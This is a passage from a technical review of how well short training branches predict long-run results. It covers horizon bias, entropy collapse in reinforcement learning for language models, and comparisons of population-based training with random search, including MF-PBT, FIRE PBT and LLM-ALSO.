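These experiments are a harsher test than branching by hand. The second program chose its settings again every 10 steps for 25,000 steps, so even a slight preference for lower rates could build up, while a team that branches three times makes only three choices. Population-based training involves many more choices, and its hyperparameters can collapse in a similar way, as the next section describes.

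### Evidence that the bias can be small

Short horizons have also worked well. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) adjusted the learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) every 10 steps, based on only the last five steps. To measure the effect of the short horizon, they compared their method with tuning based on the entire run, using shortened training runs.

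On three small regression datasets, the full horizon cut the average test error from 30 to 14, from 100 to 49 and by almost 40%, respectively. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, both versions had a test loss of 0.45. In longer Fashion-MNIST runs, extending the horizon from 5 to 200 steps raised the loss slightly, from 0.386 to 0.400. The 200-step version used the same amount of computation as the 5-step version, so it made fewer adjustments.

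In one case, with 4,000-step runs on the first regression dataset, the full-horizon version ended with an average error of 5.2, compared with 0.93 for the five-step version. The full-horizon version used about 30 times as much computation but adjusted its settings only 30 times, while the five-step version adjusted them 400 times. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more frequent adjustments can outweigh the bias from a shorter horizon. A team with a fixed number of branch steps faces a similar choice between a few long comparisons and many short ones.

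The results don't fit the quadratic theory neatly. The regression experiments trained on the full dataset at every step, so their gradients had no sampling noise, while Fashion-MNIST used batches of 50 images. The theory therefore predicts more bias on Fashion-MNIST, but the longer horizon helped on the regression data instead. Part of that gain may have come from the extra computation and from restarting the run after every adjustment.

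*Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues, 2021) argues that the bias depends on the kind of setting. A learning rate mainly changes how fast training converges, while weight decay and data augmentation, which alters the training examples, change the solution it converges to. The paper notes that earlier work had not observed the bias for settings of the second kind. In its experiments, tuning task weights and augmentations with a lookahead of a single fine-tuning step still improved the final models.

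The argument assumes that training has nearly converged each time the settings change, and the method includes an optional warm-up period to bring it to that point. A reinforcement learning branch usually ends long before it converges. A new data mix or KL penalty may therefore change the final result in ways the short-run score doesn't show. Raghu and colleagues' method also cannot tune learning rates, so their results do not test the case Wu and colleagues found most harmful.

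### What reinforcement learning adds

In the quadratic model, changing the learning rate does not change the loss surface or the noise. In reinforcement learning, an intervention also changes the later training data, which affects what the model can learn.

For example, suppose a model solves one mathematics problem in 60% of attempts and a harder one in 10%. An intervention makes its answers more uniform, and the success rates become 90% and 1%. Average accuracy rises from 35% to 45.5%, so the branch looks like a clear improvement. But the chance that a group of eight answers to the harder problem contains at least one right answer falls from 57% to 8%. GRPO then rarely has a right answer to learn from, so the branch has little chance of improving on that problem.

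Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain why ordinary training tends to lower entropy. Entropy falls when an update makes an already likely choice more likely, and rises when it makes a rare one more likely. If a word has a probability of 0.8 and its only alternative has 0.2, the entropy is 0.50. Raising the likely word to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, while raising the rare one to 0.3 increases it to 0.61. They measure this effect with the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. The covariance stayed mostly positive during training, which means that training mostly rewarded choices the model already preferred.

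Verma describes a feedback loop in a search agent. As rewarded behaviour became more likely, the agent explored less, which made it less likely to find anything better. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

### Entropy traded for reward

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula described this trade in their experiments:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. As entropy falls to zero, accuracy approaches a ceiling of b − a. The researchers trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding tasks. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

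On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy happened in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800. Constants fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. A short run could therefore be very informative about the rest of the same run.

Choosing between branches is harder, because an intervention can move the run along the curve faster or change the curve itself. Suppose a = 30 and b = 80 points, which gives a ceiling of 50%, and the checkpoint has an entropy of 0.5 and an accuracy of 30.5%. Branch A stays on the same curve but uses up its entropy faster, reaching 43.4% at an entropy of 0.2. Branch B still has an entropy of 0.4, but its intervention has raised b to 85, so it scores 40.2%. Greedy promotion picks A, but if both branches follow their curves to the end, A reaches 50%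 and B reaches 55%.

If the formula held, the team could compare the branches at equal entropy to tell whether a change had raised the ceiling or only sped up progress towards the old one. Branch A was at 35.2% when its entropy was 0.4, five points below B at the same entropy.

Keeping entropy up can raise final accuracy. Cui and colleagues developed two methods that restrict updates on the tokens that cause most of the entropy loss. Clip-Cov leaves some of those tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the code, KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The ceiling in the formula therefore applies to a particular training method, and a better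 intervention can raise it.

### Challenges to the formula

Later studies found that accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. After an early dip, entropy stayed near that level while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving. Without the bonus, accuracy rose sharply at first, then levelled off at a lower score. A team that saw only a short branch during that rise would have had little reason to reject training without the bonus.

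The relation between entropy and accuracy also differed between benchmarks, although the formula implies that lower entropy always goes with higher accuracy. Jin and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of −0.89 on coding questions, +0.63 on instruction-following and +0.42 on AIME 2024, while correlations on four other mathematics benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to +0.09. All of these runs trained only on mathematics, so some of the differences may reflect how well the training carried over. Even so, the differences make entropy a poor general substitute for measuring performance.

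In another of their experiments, updating the model two or four times on each batch of answers, instead of once, raised its reward on the training problems. But average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point, and pass@64 fell. A team that ranked short branches by training reward would still have preferred the extra updates.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) mathematically links this loss to the entropy curve. In its analysis, the same concentration of probability raises pass@1, lowers entropy and reduces pass@k on some prompts. The paper limits how far training may reduce each prompt's success rate. Tighter limits reduced the loss in pass@k but also the best achievable gain in pass@1. Scoring branches on both measures would reveal some of this trade-off, although a lower pass@k does not prove that a branch will finish worse.

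Other results are evidence against simply choosing the branch with more entropy. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy but did not reach the best accuracy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) found that a plain entropy bonus often made entropy grow until the model wrote incoherent text. According to that paper, the timing of entropy changes matters as well as the level. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) tests schedules that raise entropy first and lower it later, similar to the best run in the quadratic example, which kept its learning rate high until near the end.

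It is also unclear how far entropy causes the differences in performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some methods improve accuracy by deliberately reducing entropy, while other work attributes much of a model's progress to its high-entropy choices. In the paper's experiments with random rewards, the usual estimate predicted constant entropy, but the clipping rule caused it to change. Entropy can therefore fall for reasons other than the model learning which answers are right.

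The formula is therefore most useful for runs that resemble those of Cui and colleagues, with no entropy control and no change of method partway through. If one branch scores higher than another but its entropy falls much faster, that is a reason to run both branches longer. Logging entropy adds little overhead, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that measurements on training prompts carry over well to unseen prompts.

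### Which interventions carry the most risk

The theory suggests which short-run gains are likely to last. The ranking below is an inference from the mechanisms above, because none of these studies measured prediction accuracy separately for each kind of intervention.

| Intervention | Expected risk | What a short branch may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | High | Less noise now, but slower progress in flat directions |
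| Lower sampling temperature or weaker entropy control | High | More reward now, but fewer new solutions to learn from |
| Weaker or stronger KL penalty | High | Later drift, or a penalty that eventually blocks progress |
| More updates per batch | High | Overfitting and less varied answers |
| New data mix or harder problems | Medium | Benefits that appear only after the model learns the new material |
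| More answers per prompt | Low per step | The extra computation that each step needs |
| Fix for a faulty answer checker | Low | Little, if the fault affected training throughout |

The first four rows don't always mislead in the same direction. Loosening the KL penalty may give a quick gain that later fades, but it may also help a run improve again after it has stalled because its reference model is out of date, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Raising the learning rate can look harmful at first but improve results once the rate is later decayed. It can also make training unstable after the branch has ended.

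Reducing the noise itself is safer than lowering the learning rate to limit its effect. In the quadratic example, halving σ² in the constant-rate run would cut the loss caused by noise in the steep direction from 0.17 to 0.08, without slowing progress in the flat direction. Sampling more answers per prompt has a similar effect in GRPO, but a fair comparison gives both branches the same amount of computation rather than the same number of steps.

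A bug fix is the clearest case of a steady benefit. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, repairing it improves the training signal at every later step, and there is no obvious reason for the advantage to reverse. The main danger is that the noise described in the previous section will hide the benefit. A fix that adds half a point can easily score worse in a single-seed comparison, so a team with good independent evidence of the bug should repair it even if the short branch shows no gain.

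For the riskier changes, scoring both branches at several points within the horizon can give early warning that their curves will cross. In the quadratic example, the greedy run's lead over the constant rate was 0.09 after 10 steps, 0.08 after 20 and 0.02 after 40, and it disappeared about 10 steps later. A shrinking lead is a good reason to extend both branches before promoting either, although it doesn't prove that the curves will cross, and noisy scores can hide the trend.

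## Long controlled comparisons: population-based training against random search

Population-based training (PBT) may repeat greedy promotion hundreds of times in a single run, so errors in the short-run scores can add up. Researchers have compared PBT with equally large groups of agents that train without promotion. Most of these comparisons use games and simulated robots, where very long runs are practical, but a study from November 2026 tests the method on language models.

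### PBT step by step

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train a population of agents side by side. Each agent has its own weights and its own hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the method works as follows:

1. Each agent trains under its own settings.
2. The program scores each agent by its average reward over the last ten episodes.
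3. After an interval of 1 to 10 million steps, the program compares the agent's score with those of the others.
4. An agent in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random agent from the top 20%.
5. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value, and training resumes.

The interval between PBT's comparisons is the branch horizon, and every copy is a new branch from a winner's latest checkpoint. The winner keeps training with its old settings, so it is a no-change control for its copies. Unlike an experiment that branches from one checkpoint, PBT also compares agents with different histories. An agent can therefore be replaced because of an unlucky start rather than its settings.

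In these first experiments, PBT beat random search with the same number of agents and steps. It reached 106% of human performance on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks, against 93% for random search. The scores were 181% against 147% on four Atari games and 39% against 36% on six small StarCraft II tasks. But Jaderberg and colleagues already called the method "inherently greedy" and found that small populations did worse. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, PBT scored 9,001 with 80 agents, against 6,506 for random search. With ten agents, PBT scored 5,509, against 5,635 for random search.

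Another experiment, with 20 agents on four DeepMind Lab levels, tested which part of the copy matters. Copying both weights and settings beat random search on all four. Copying only the weights beat it on two, and copying only the settings beat it on one.

### Why random search is the right control

Random search draws settings for each agent at the start, trains every agent to the end with those settings, and keeps the best. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) describes it as population-based training (PBT) with an infinite interval between selections. If both methods use the same number of agents, the same starting distribution and the same number of steps, they differ only in that PBT replaces some agents with copies of others during training and then changes the copies' settings. If random search wins, those replacements and changes did more harm than good.

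Random search also can't adjust a learning rate during the run. PBT should therefore have an advantage whenever the best setting changes over time, so a loss to random search is stronger evidence against PBT.

Population-based training (PBT) never finishes training the agents it discards, so the comparison with random search measures the net effect of all the promotions, not how often PBT chooses correctly between two agents.

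### From 50 million steps to a billion

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on five tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. The tasks run in Brax, a fast physics simulator. The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Each method trained 32 agents, and the researchers repeated every experiment with seven seeds.

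The methods varied two settings, the learning rate and the entropy cost, which controls how strongly training encourages the agent to try a range of actions. Every million steps, PBT replaced the bottom quarter of the agents with copies of the top quarter and multiplied the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.25. The score was the average reward over 512 episodes, which kept scoring noise relatively low.

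The table gives the score of the best agent, averaged over the middle half of the seeds. The last column shows the paper's method, MF-PBT, which selects at several intervals at once.

| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 1 billion steps | Random search, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
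| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

The clearest reversal was on Walker2D, where PBT led random search by 15% after 50 million steps but trailed it by 45% after a billion. Between those two measurements, PBT's best agent gained 48 points, while random search's gained almost 3,700. PBT also finished below a single PPO agent with default settings, which scored 4,261.

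The results on the other tasks were less dramatic. On Ant and HalfCheetah, PBT and random search performed almost equally at 50 million steps, but PBT then fell behind by 13% and 7%, respectively. On Humanoid, PBT was already 7% behind at 50 million steps and finished 9% behind.

On Hopper, PBT did not fall behind random search. Neither method improved much after 50 million steps, so PBT lost little by selecting on early scores. Better solutions existed, since MF-PBT reached 2,819. Doulazmi and colleagues also saw PBT's performance drop sharply in many individual runs on Hopper and Humanoid.

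A study that stopped at 50 million steps, Brax's default for most of these tasks, would have found PBT level with or ahead of random search on four of the five tasks. Stopping early can therefore mislead comparisons between training methods, as it can comparisons between branches. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022), from which Doulazmi and colleagues took the million-step interval, trained for 150 million steps in total. It used a different interval for Humanoid, so Doulazmi and colleagues' PBT baseline may be weaker than it needed to be on that task.

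PB2, a variant of PBT, replaces PBT's random changes to settings with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick promising values. In the same experiments, PB2 matched or beat PBT on most tasks but fell behind random search in the long run. PB2 was at some disadvantage because its designers intended it for populations of about eight.

*To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) shows that the Bayesian variants of population-based training are guaranteed to approach only the greedy schedule of settings, which maximises each short-term gain. Earlier work had claimed that they approach the best possible schedule as training goes on. In the paper's experiments, the Bayesian variants tended to be greedier than the other variants, which helped on tasks where short-term gains led to long-term ones and hurt on the rest.

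### Two ways to collapse

Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish two failures. In hyperparameter collapse, the population settles on values that bring immediate gains. Lowering the learning rate usually raises the score at once, as in the noisy quadratic model, so agents with low rates replace agents with high ones. A low rate also makes it harder to find a better solution within the next interval. Any agent given a higher rate is therefore replaced in turn, and the rates keep falling.

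One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million of 3 billion steps. The task has strong local optima, such as running on one leg. An agent that starts to use its other leg scores worse for a while, and selection every million steps removes it before the change can raise its score.

In diversity collapse, the population fills with copies of a few agents. This can happen even if all the settings are good. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments and found that every final agent descended from a single starting agent.

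By a rough calculation from population genetics, if every ranking were pure luck, a population of 32 agents that replaces a quarter of its members each round would all descend from one starting agent after about 100 rounds on average. With a round every million steps, that is a tenth of a billion-step run. Real differences between agents would usually make it happen sooner.

To separate the two failures, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all 32 agents the same default settings and never changed them. PBT could still copy weights, but the hyperparameters could not collapse. The control was 32 independent agents with the same settings.

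PBT still fell behind the independent agents in some cases, and only the loss of diversity can explain this. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights alone beat the independent agents, but PBT's performance dropped when it also tuned the hyperparameters. The failure on Walker2D therefore looks like hyperparameter collapse. PBT had promoted useful weights, but the hyperparameters copied with them hindered later training.

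The diversity problem is extreme for a team with one mainline, because its first promotion leaves only one lineage. Keeping old checkpoints may not help much. Doulazmi and colleagues tested a version of PBT that stored the 16 best agents so far and returned them to the population every 50 rounds. On Hopper, this repaired the sudden drops in performance. On Humanoid, the stored agents soon all came from the same local optimum, so there was nothing better to return to. Methods that search a tree of runs can avoid this only if they also keep branches that currently score worse.

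Using a larger population does not reliably help either. With 80 agents, PBT improved greatly on Hopper but still did poorly on Walker2D. On Humanoid, going from 16 to 32 agents helped a lot, but PBT did worse with 64 than with 32. Doulazmi and colleagues suggest that a large population finds a strong local optimum sooner and then stops exploring.

*Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Cheng, 2024) presents a method meant to protect "late bloomers", agents that would do well if they had more time. The method pairs agents at random, and the weaker agent in each pair copies the stronger one's weights. A below-average agent can keep its own weights if it is paired with an even weaker one, so the population stays more varied. The method beat PBT and PB2 on a set of standard control tasks. It still compares agents by current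 performance, so it doesn't identify late bloomers and only slows their loss.

### How long to wait before selecting

If short intervals cause the harm, longer ones should reduce it. Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT with 32 agents at intervals of 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Most of the versions with longer intervals beat random search. So selecting agents by their intermediate scores can work better than not selecting, even over a billion steps, if the agents train for long enough between rounds.

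The best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. With a longer interval, poor agents use compute for longer and the settings adapt less often.

*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) found the same dependence in separate experiments with populations of eight. It tested five PBT variants with intervals of 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% of the training budget. The variants did best with the two longer intervals on Humanoid and with the two shorter ones on Hopper. This fits the results in the table above, where selection every million steps hurt PBT on Humanoid but not on Hopper.

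The intervals in the Brax experiments range from 0.1% to 5% of the run. A 100-step branch in a 2,000-step run is also 5%, so branching by hand is closer to the slow versions of PBT than to the version that failed on Walker2D. The comparison is loose, because even a slow PBT population keeps many lineages, while branching by hand keeps only a single mainline.

In the interval experiments, going from 1 to 50 million steps also both lengthens each comparison and cuts the number of selection rounds from about 1,000 to 20. With purely random rankings, about five of the 32 original lineages would survive 20 rounds. The better results may therefore come from more accurate scores, greater diversity or both. Keeping the short interval but replacing fewer agents each time would help separate these effects. Doulazmi and colleagues mention changing the replacement rate as another possible remedy, but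 they kept it at the standard 25% throughout.

### MF-PBT: several intervals at once

MF-PBT avoids having to choose one interval. It divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. When a group's turn comes, the program ranks its agents and treats each quarter differently:

- The top two agents continue unchanged and serve as models for copying.
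- The next two also continue unchanged.
- The next two may give way to better agents from other groups.
- The bottom two become altered copies of the top two.

What an agent copies from another group depends on which group is slower. If an agent in a fast group scores worse than one in a slower group, it copies that agent's weights and settings. When the slower group is ahead, the fast group has probably been too greedy, so the program restarts part of the fast group from the better solution.

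If the better agent comes from a faster group, an agent in the slow group copies only its weights. It takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. For example, suppose a fast agent has reached a score of 9,000 by cutting its learning rate to 0.00002, while a slow agent has 8,500 and the best agent in its group uses a rate of 0.0003. The slow agent copies the fast agent's weights and continues training at 0.0003, so it gains the fast agent's progress without the low rate that would limit further learning.

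Doulazmi and colleagues tested this rule against a version that always copied settings along with weights, and against four separate groups with no copying between them. The original rule gave better results than either, both during training and at the end.

A team that branches by hand could use the same idea. If a branch with a lower learning rate wins, the team can continue the main run from that branch's weights at the old rate. This would not undo every effect of the short-term gain. If a language model has lost policy entropy, for example, that loss is in its weights, so restoring the old settings may not bring back the variety in its answers.

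MF-PBT beat both PBT and random search on all five tasks, at 50 million steps and at 1 billion. In one Humanoid run of 3 billion steps, the learning rate in the best agent's lineage rose briefly and then fell. It then declined slowly while the lineage was in the slow groups, and the fast groups cut it sharply near the end. This resembles the best schedule in the quadratic example.

MF-PBT has its own settings to choose. A more even set of intervals, at 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps, did slightly better on Hopper and Walker2D but much worse on Humanoid. The researchers also chose the population size from trials on Humanoid, where MF-PBT has one of its largest leads. Five tasks are therefore not enough to support their claim that it will always match the best single interval.

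### FIRE PBT: judging agents by how fast they improve

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, had earlier proposed a different solution. FIRE PBT tries to predict which agents will do well later instead of waiting to find out. It rests on two assumptions:

- If two networks perform about equally well and train with the same or similar settings, the one that is improving faster will end up better.
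- With fixed settings, training curves are concave, which means that improvement slows down over time and never speeds up again.

The method divides the agents into a chain of groups. The last group selects greedily by current score, as in ordinary PBT. Each earlier group, called a parent, is meant to produce weights that improve quickly once they train with the settings of the next group, its child. A parent can keep a high learning rate because the method judges its agents by how well they do after switching to the child's lower rate.

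Separate workers, the evaluators, do the judging:

1. An evaluator copies the weights of the parent agent that has waited longest for an evaluation.
2. It copies the settings of the best agent in the child group.
3. It trains with this combination while the program records its score at regular points.
4. The program compares the resulting curve with those of the other parent agents. Faster improvement gives the parent agent a higher fitness, which decides whether it survives in its own group.
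5. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the child agent, the child agent takes over its weights. If that becomes unlikely, the evaluator moves on to another parent agent.

This is a systematic version of the previous section's remedy, in which the team lowers the learning rate in a throwaway copy of each branch before scoring it.

A weak network often improves quickly, so rates of improvement should be compared at similar scores. The program first smooths the two curves and finds the section where their scores are similar. Suppose one curve rises from 50% to 62% in 1,000 steps, and another rises from 60% to 63% in 500. The first curve gains more overall, but 10 of its 12 points come from below 60%, where progress is easier. If it gained only 1.5 points in the 500 steps after reaching 60%, the second curve's gain is 1.5 points larger.

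When two curves have no scores in common, the program lowers the higher curve by a constant and checks whether it would still win. The second assumption justifies this step, because the network with the higher score should be on a flatter part of its curve. If it is still improving faster, its advantage is probably real.

#### Results

The first test used ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, and tuned only the learning rate. Each method trained 50 workers in each of five experiments. Dalibard and Jaderberg then took the best schedule from each experiment and trained a new network with it from scratch. PBT's schedules averaged only 71.7% test accuracy because PBT cut the learning rate too early. FIRE PBT's averaged 76.5%, practically the same as the 76.6% from a hand-tuned schedule. The hand-tuned result also involved some search, since its 50 workers tried different overall scales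 for the schedule.

The reinforcement learning test trained two simulated robots, Ant and Humanoid, with the V-MPO algorithm. Training lasted 6 billion steps, with a selection every 60 million. FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher scores than both PBT and random search.

Each method had three runs in this test. The 50 workers in a run copy from one another, so each run counts as one repetition. With three runs per method, a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. The ImageNet evidence is much stronger, but it comes from training on a fixed dataset.

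### Prediction or patience

Doulazmi and colleagues call FIRE PBT's first assumption "quite strong". They think the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself, so MF-PBT trains some agents for longer before evaluating them.

In a simple example of how the assumption can fail, two networks have the same settings and both score 60. The first is approaching a ceiling of 65 and the second a ceiling of 75, but the first closes the gap to its ceiling five times as fast. After 1,000 steps, the first has gained 3.2 points and the second 2.7. Their scores are equal again at about 1,500 steps, and the second eventually finishes ten points ahead. An agent stuck running on one leg could look like the first network. The second assumption is doubtful for similar reasons, since the score of a network that improves late may stay flat and then rise steeply.

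MF-PBT also relies on shorter-run results to predict longer-run ones. Even in its slowest group, selection happens every 50 million steps, which is only 5% of a billion-step run. On Humanoid, the longest interval in the single-interval test performed best, so an even longer one might have done better.

Doulazmi and colleagues did not test FIRE PBT. They explain that neither it nor V-MPO has public code, that the FIRE paper leaves out key details such as how it smooths the curves, and that one ImageNet experiment would take 200 days of computation on a TPU, Google's AI chip. These are fair practical reasons, although the FIRE paper does name its smoothing method, a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. The two remedies therefore lack a direct comparison on the same tasks.

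Chebykin and colleagues tested FIRE PBT with eight agents, and it came last of the five existing variants. They think its groups were probably too small, which seems likely because Dalibard and Jaderberg used 8 agents per group for images and 18 for reinforcement learning, plus the evaluators. Chebykin and colleagues left out MF-PBT because they considered eight agents too few to divide into groups. The result is weak evidence about FIRE PBT at its intended size, but it suggests that neither remedy suits a team that can run only a handful of branches.

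The paper's own method, Iterated PBT, needs only one small population. It starts with an interval of 1% of the budget and doubles the interval whenever progress stalls. At each restart, half of the agents get new random weights. The others keep their old weights, shrunk and with added noise, which preserves some of what they have learned while making it easier to leave a local optimum.

Across four image tasks and four robot tasks, each repeated eight times, Iterated PBT beat all five variants when their intervals were untuned. When each variant used its best interval for each task, which took four runs instead of one, only one variant scored higher than Iterated PBT, and the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the interval constant hurt performance more than any other change tested. Using short comparisons early, when progress is fast, and longer ones later therefore seems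 to avoid some of the harm from short horizons.

### Language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies PBT to RLVR. It compares a population of eight models with eight independent runs given the same amount of computation. The models have 4 or 9 billion parameters and train on logic puzzles, a mixture of reasoning tasks, and two benchmarks in which the model uses software tools. On all four benchmarks, the population had a higher average test score and kept its lead until training ended, after 66 or 90 hours per model.

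The researchers replaced weak models with copies of stronger ones much less often than ordinary PBT does, because validation scores are noisy and because frequent copying reduces diversity. On the puzzles, each score comes from two answers to each of 229 questions, which gives a standard error of at least 2 points at an accuracy of 77%. The program acts only on models in the bottom quarter. If one of these trails the best model by more than a set margin, the program changes the model's settings but keeps its weights. It replaces the model only if the gap is larger still. The program also compares models after equal computing time instead of equal numbers of steps.

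The puzzle experiments include a version that copies models but never changes the settings. The table shows test accuracy over the last fifth of training, for runs that started with good settings and runs that started with deliberately poor ones. "Best" means the model with the highest validation score.

| Method | Good settings, average | Good settings, best | Poor settings, average | Poor settings, best |
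|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

With good settings, selection raised the average by about 2 points but hardly changed the best model. A team that needs only one final model would have done just as well with eight independent runs. (Each population again counts as a single repetition.)

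With poor settings, which included a high learning rate and more updates per batch, the independent runs improved at first and then collapsed. Copying alone prevented most of the damage, because healthy models replaced failing ones. Changing the settings added another 6 points. Short-run scores work well for identifying failing models, because a collapsed model is easy to tell from a healthy one even with noisy measurements. Choosing between healthy models is harder, and selection gained almost nothing in that case.

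Some of the difference between the full method and the independent runs may also come from the sampling temperature used for evaluation, which the full method could change and the independent runs kept fixed. This cannot explain the 2-point gain with good settings, because the copying-only version could not change the temperature either and had the same average as the full method.

The population did not fall behind, unlike PBT on Walker2D. The gentler replacement rule may be one reason, but these runs were also much shorter, at a few hundred training iterations on the puzzles. In the puzzle run that started from good settings, the learning rate rose early and fell later, and the number of answers per prompt tended to grow towards the end, so the settings did not simply collapse.

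Xu and colleagues also tested whether the final settings were useful by themselves. On the mixture of reasoning tasks, they combined the final population's settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it from the start. These models beat the original independent runs but not the population. Settings that work well late in a run are therefore not enough to reproduce the population's results in a new run, and part of the population's advantage came from passing on successful weights during training.

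## Reports from systems that branch during training

Population-based training changes settings at random, but in several systems from 2026, a language model studies the run and proposes a few changes. LLM-ALSO and LLMZero test these changes on branches from saved checkpoints, while other systems change the live run directly or train a new version for each idea. None of the reports on these systems measures how well short-run scores predict long-run outcomes, but some include enough detail to check individual decisions.

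### LLM-ALSO: seven branches per checkpoint

Wu and colleagues built LLM-ALSO for teams of agents that rarely receive any reward. They tested it on tasks from Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents move around a grid and cooperate to collect food. Agents that move at random seldom collect anything, so they have little to learn from at first.

LLM-ALSO adds an extra reward during training that pays the agents for getting closer to success. It uses potential-based reward shaping, which gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that describes how promising the state is. Moving from s to s' then earns

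r = β(γΦ(s') − Φ(s)),

where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 0.40 to 0.50 earns 0.095, and the step back costs 0.104. Agents therefore gain nothing by walking back and forth. Over a whole episode, the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted total depends only on the first and last states. In the standard version, this leaves the best policy unchanged. Wu and colleagues do not assume that guarantee for their version, because its potential also depends on earlier events in the episode.

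The potential is a weighted average of six components, such as exploring the map, approaching food and being ready to collect it together. One language model, the Critic, reads the scores and a summary of the agents' behaviour and diagnoses what is limiting their performance. Another, the Generator, proposes a new strength for the potential and new weights for its components. Neither model can write arbitrary reward code or control the agents.

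In the shorter of two schedules, the interventions come at 1.0 and 1.5 million steps out of 2.05 million. The procedure at each checkpoint is:

1. A no-change control continues with the current shaping.
2. Three branches try the Generator's first proposals.
3. The language models study the results and propose three more, which start from the same checkpoint.
4. A fixed rule, the validation gate, compares the candidates with the control. If one clearly wins, its final state and its shaping become the mainline.

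The gate scores every branch on the original reward:

S = 0.35L + 0.35A + 0.20F + 0.10B − 0.10(B − L) − 0.10D.

L is the average of the last few evaluations, A summarises the whole branch by the area under its curve, F is the final evaluation and B is the best one. D is the standard deviation of the last few evaluations. The term B − L penalises a branch for a brief spike, and it exactly cancels the credit for B:

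S = 0.45L + 0.35A + 0.20F − 0.10D.

A branch therefore gets no separate credit for a lucky peak, which limits the bias from picking the best checkpoint within a branch. However, the weight on A favours quick improvement, so a branch that dips before overtaking the control loses points for the dip even if it finishes ahead.

### One promotion and one rejection

Wu and colleagues publish the branch scores for one run with two agents and one food item on a 10-by-10 grid. The comparison at 1.0 million steps covers the control and the first round of proposals.

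| Branch | Score from 1.0M steps | Margin | Score from 1.5M steps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.216 | – | 0.765 | – |
| Round 1, first | 0.275 | +0.058 | 0.627 | −0.138 |
| Round 1, second | 0.383 | +0.167 | 0.756 | −0.009 |
| Round 1, third | 0.254 | +0.038 | 0.767 | +0.002 |
| Round 2, first | – | – | 0.686 | −0.079 |
| Round 2, second | – | – | 0.573 | −0.192 |
| Round 2, third | – | – | 0.570 | −0.195 |

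The gate promoted the branch with a margin of 0.167 and rejected the one with a margin of 0.002 as a near tie. The rejection was reasonable because the best of six candidates could easily lead by 0.002 through luck.

The promotion is harder to judge. All three candidates beat the control, which could mean that the old shaping had stopped helping or that the control was unlucky. If all four branches were equally good, the control would still come last one time in four. The margin of 0.167 may also reflect an early lead. The control's score rose from 0.216 at the first checkpoint to 0.765 at the second, or about 0.11 per 100,000 steps, so the margin equals roughly 150,000 steps of training at that rate. Such a lead can disappear once both curves level off.

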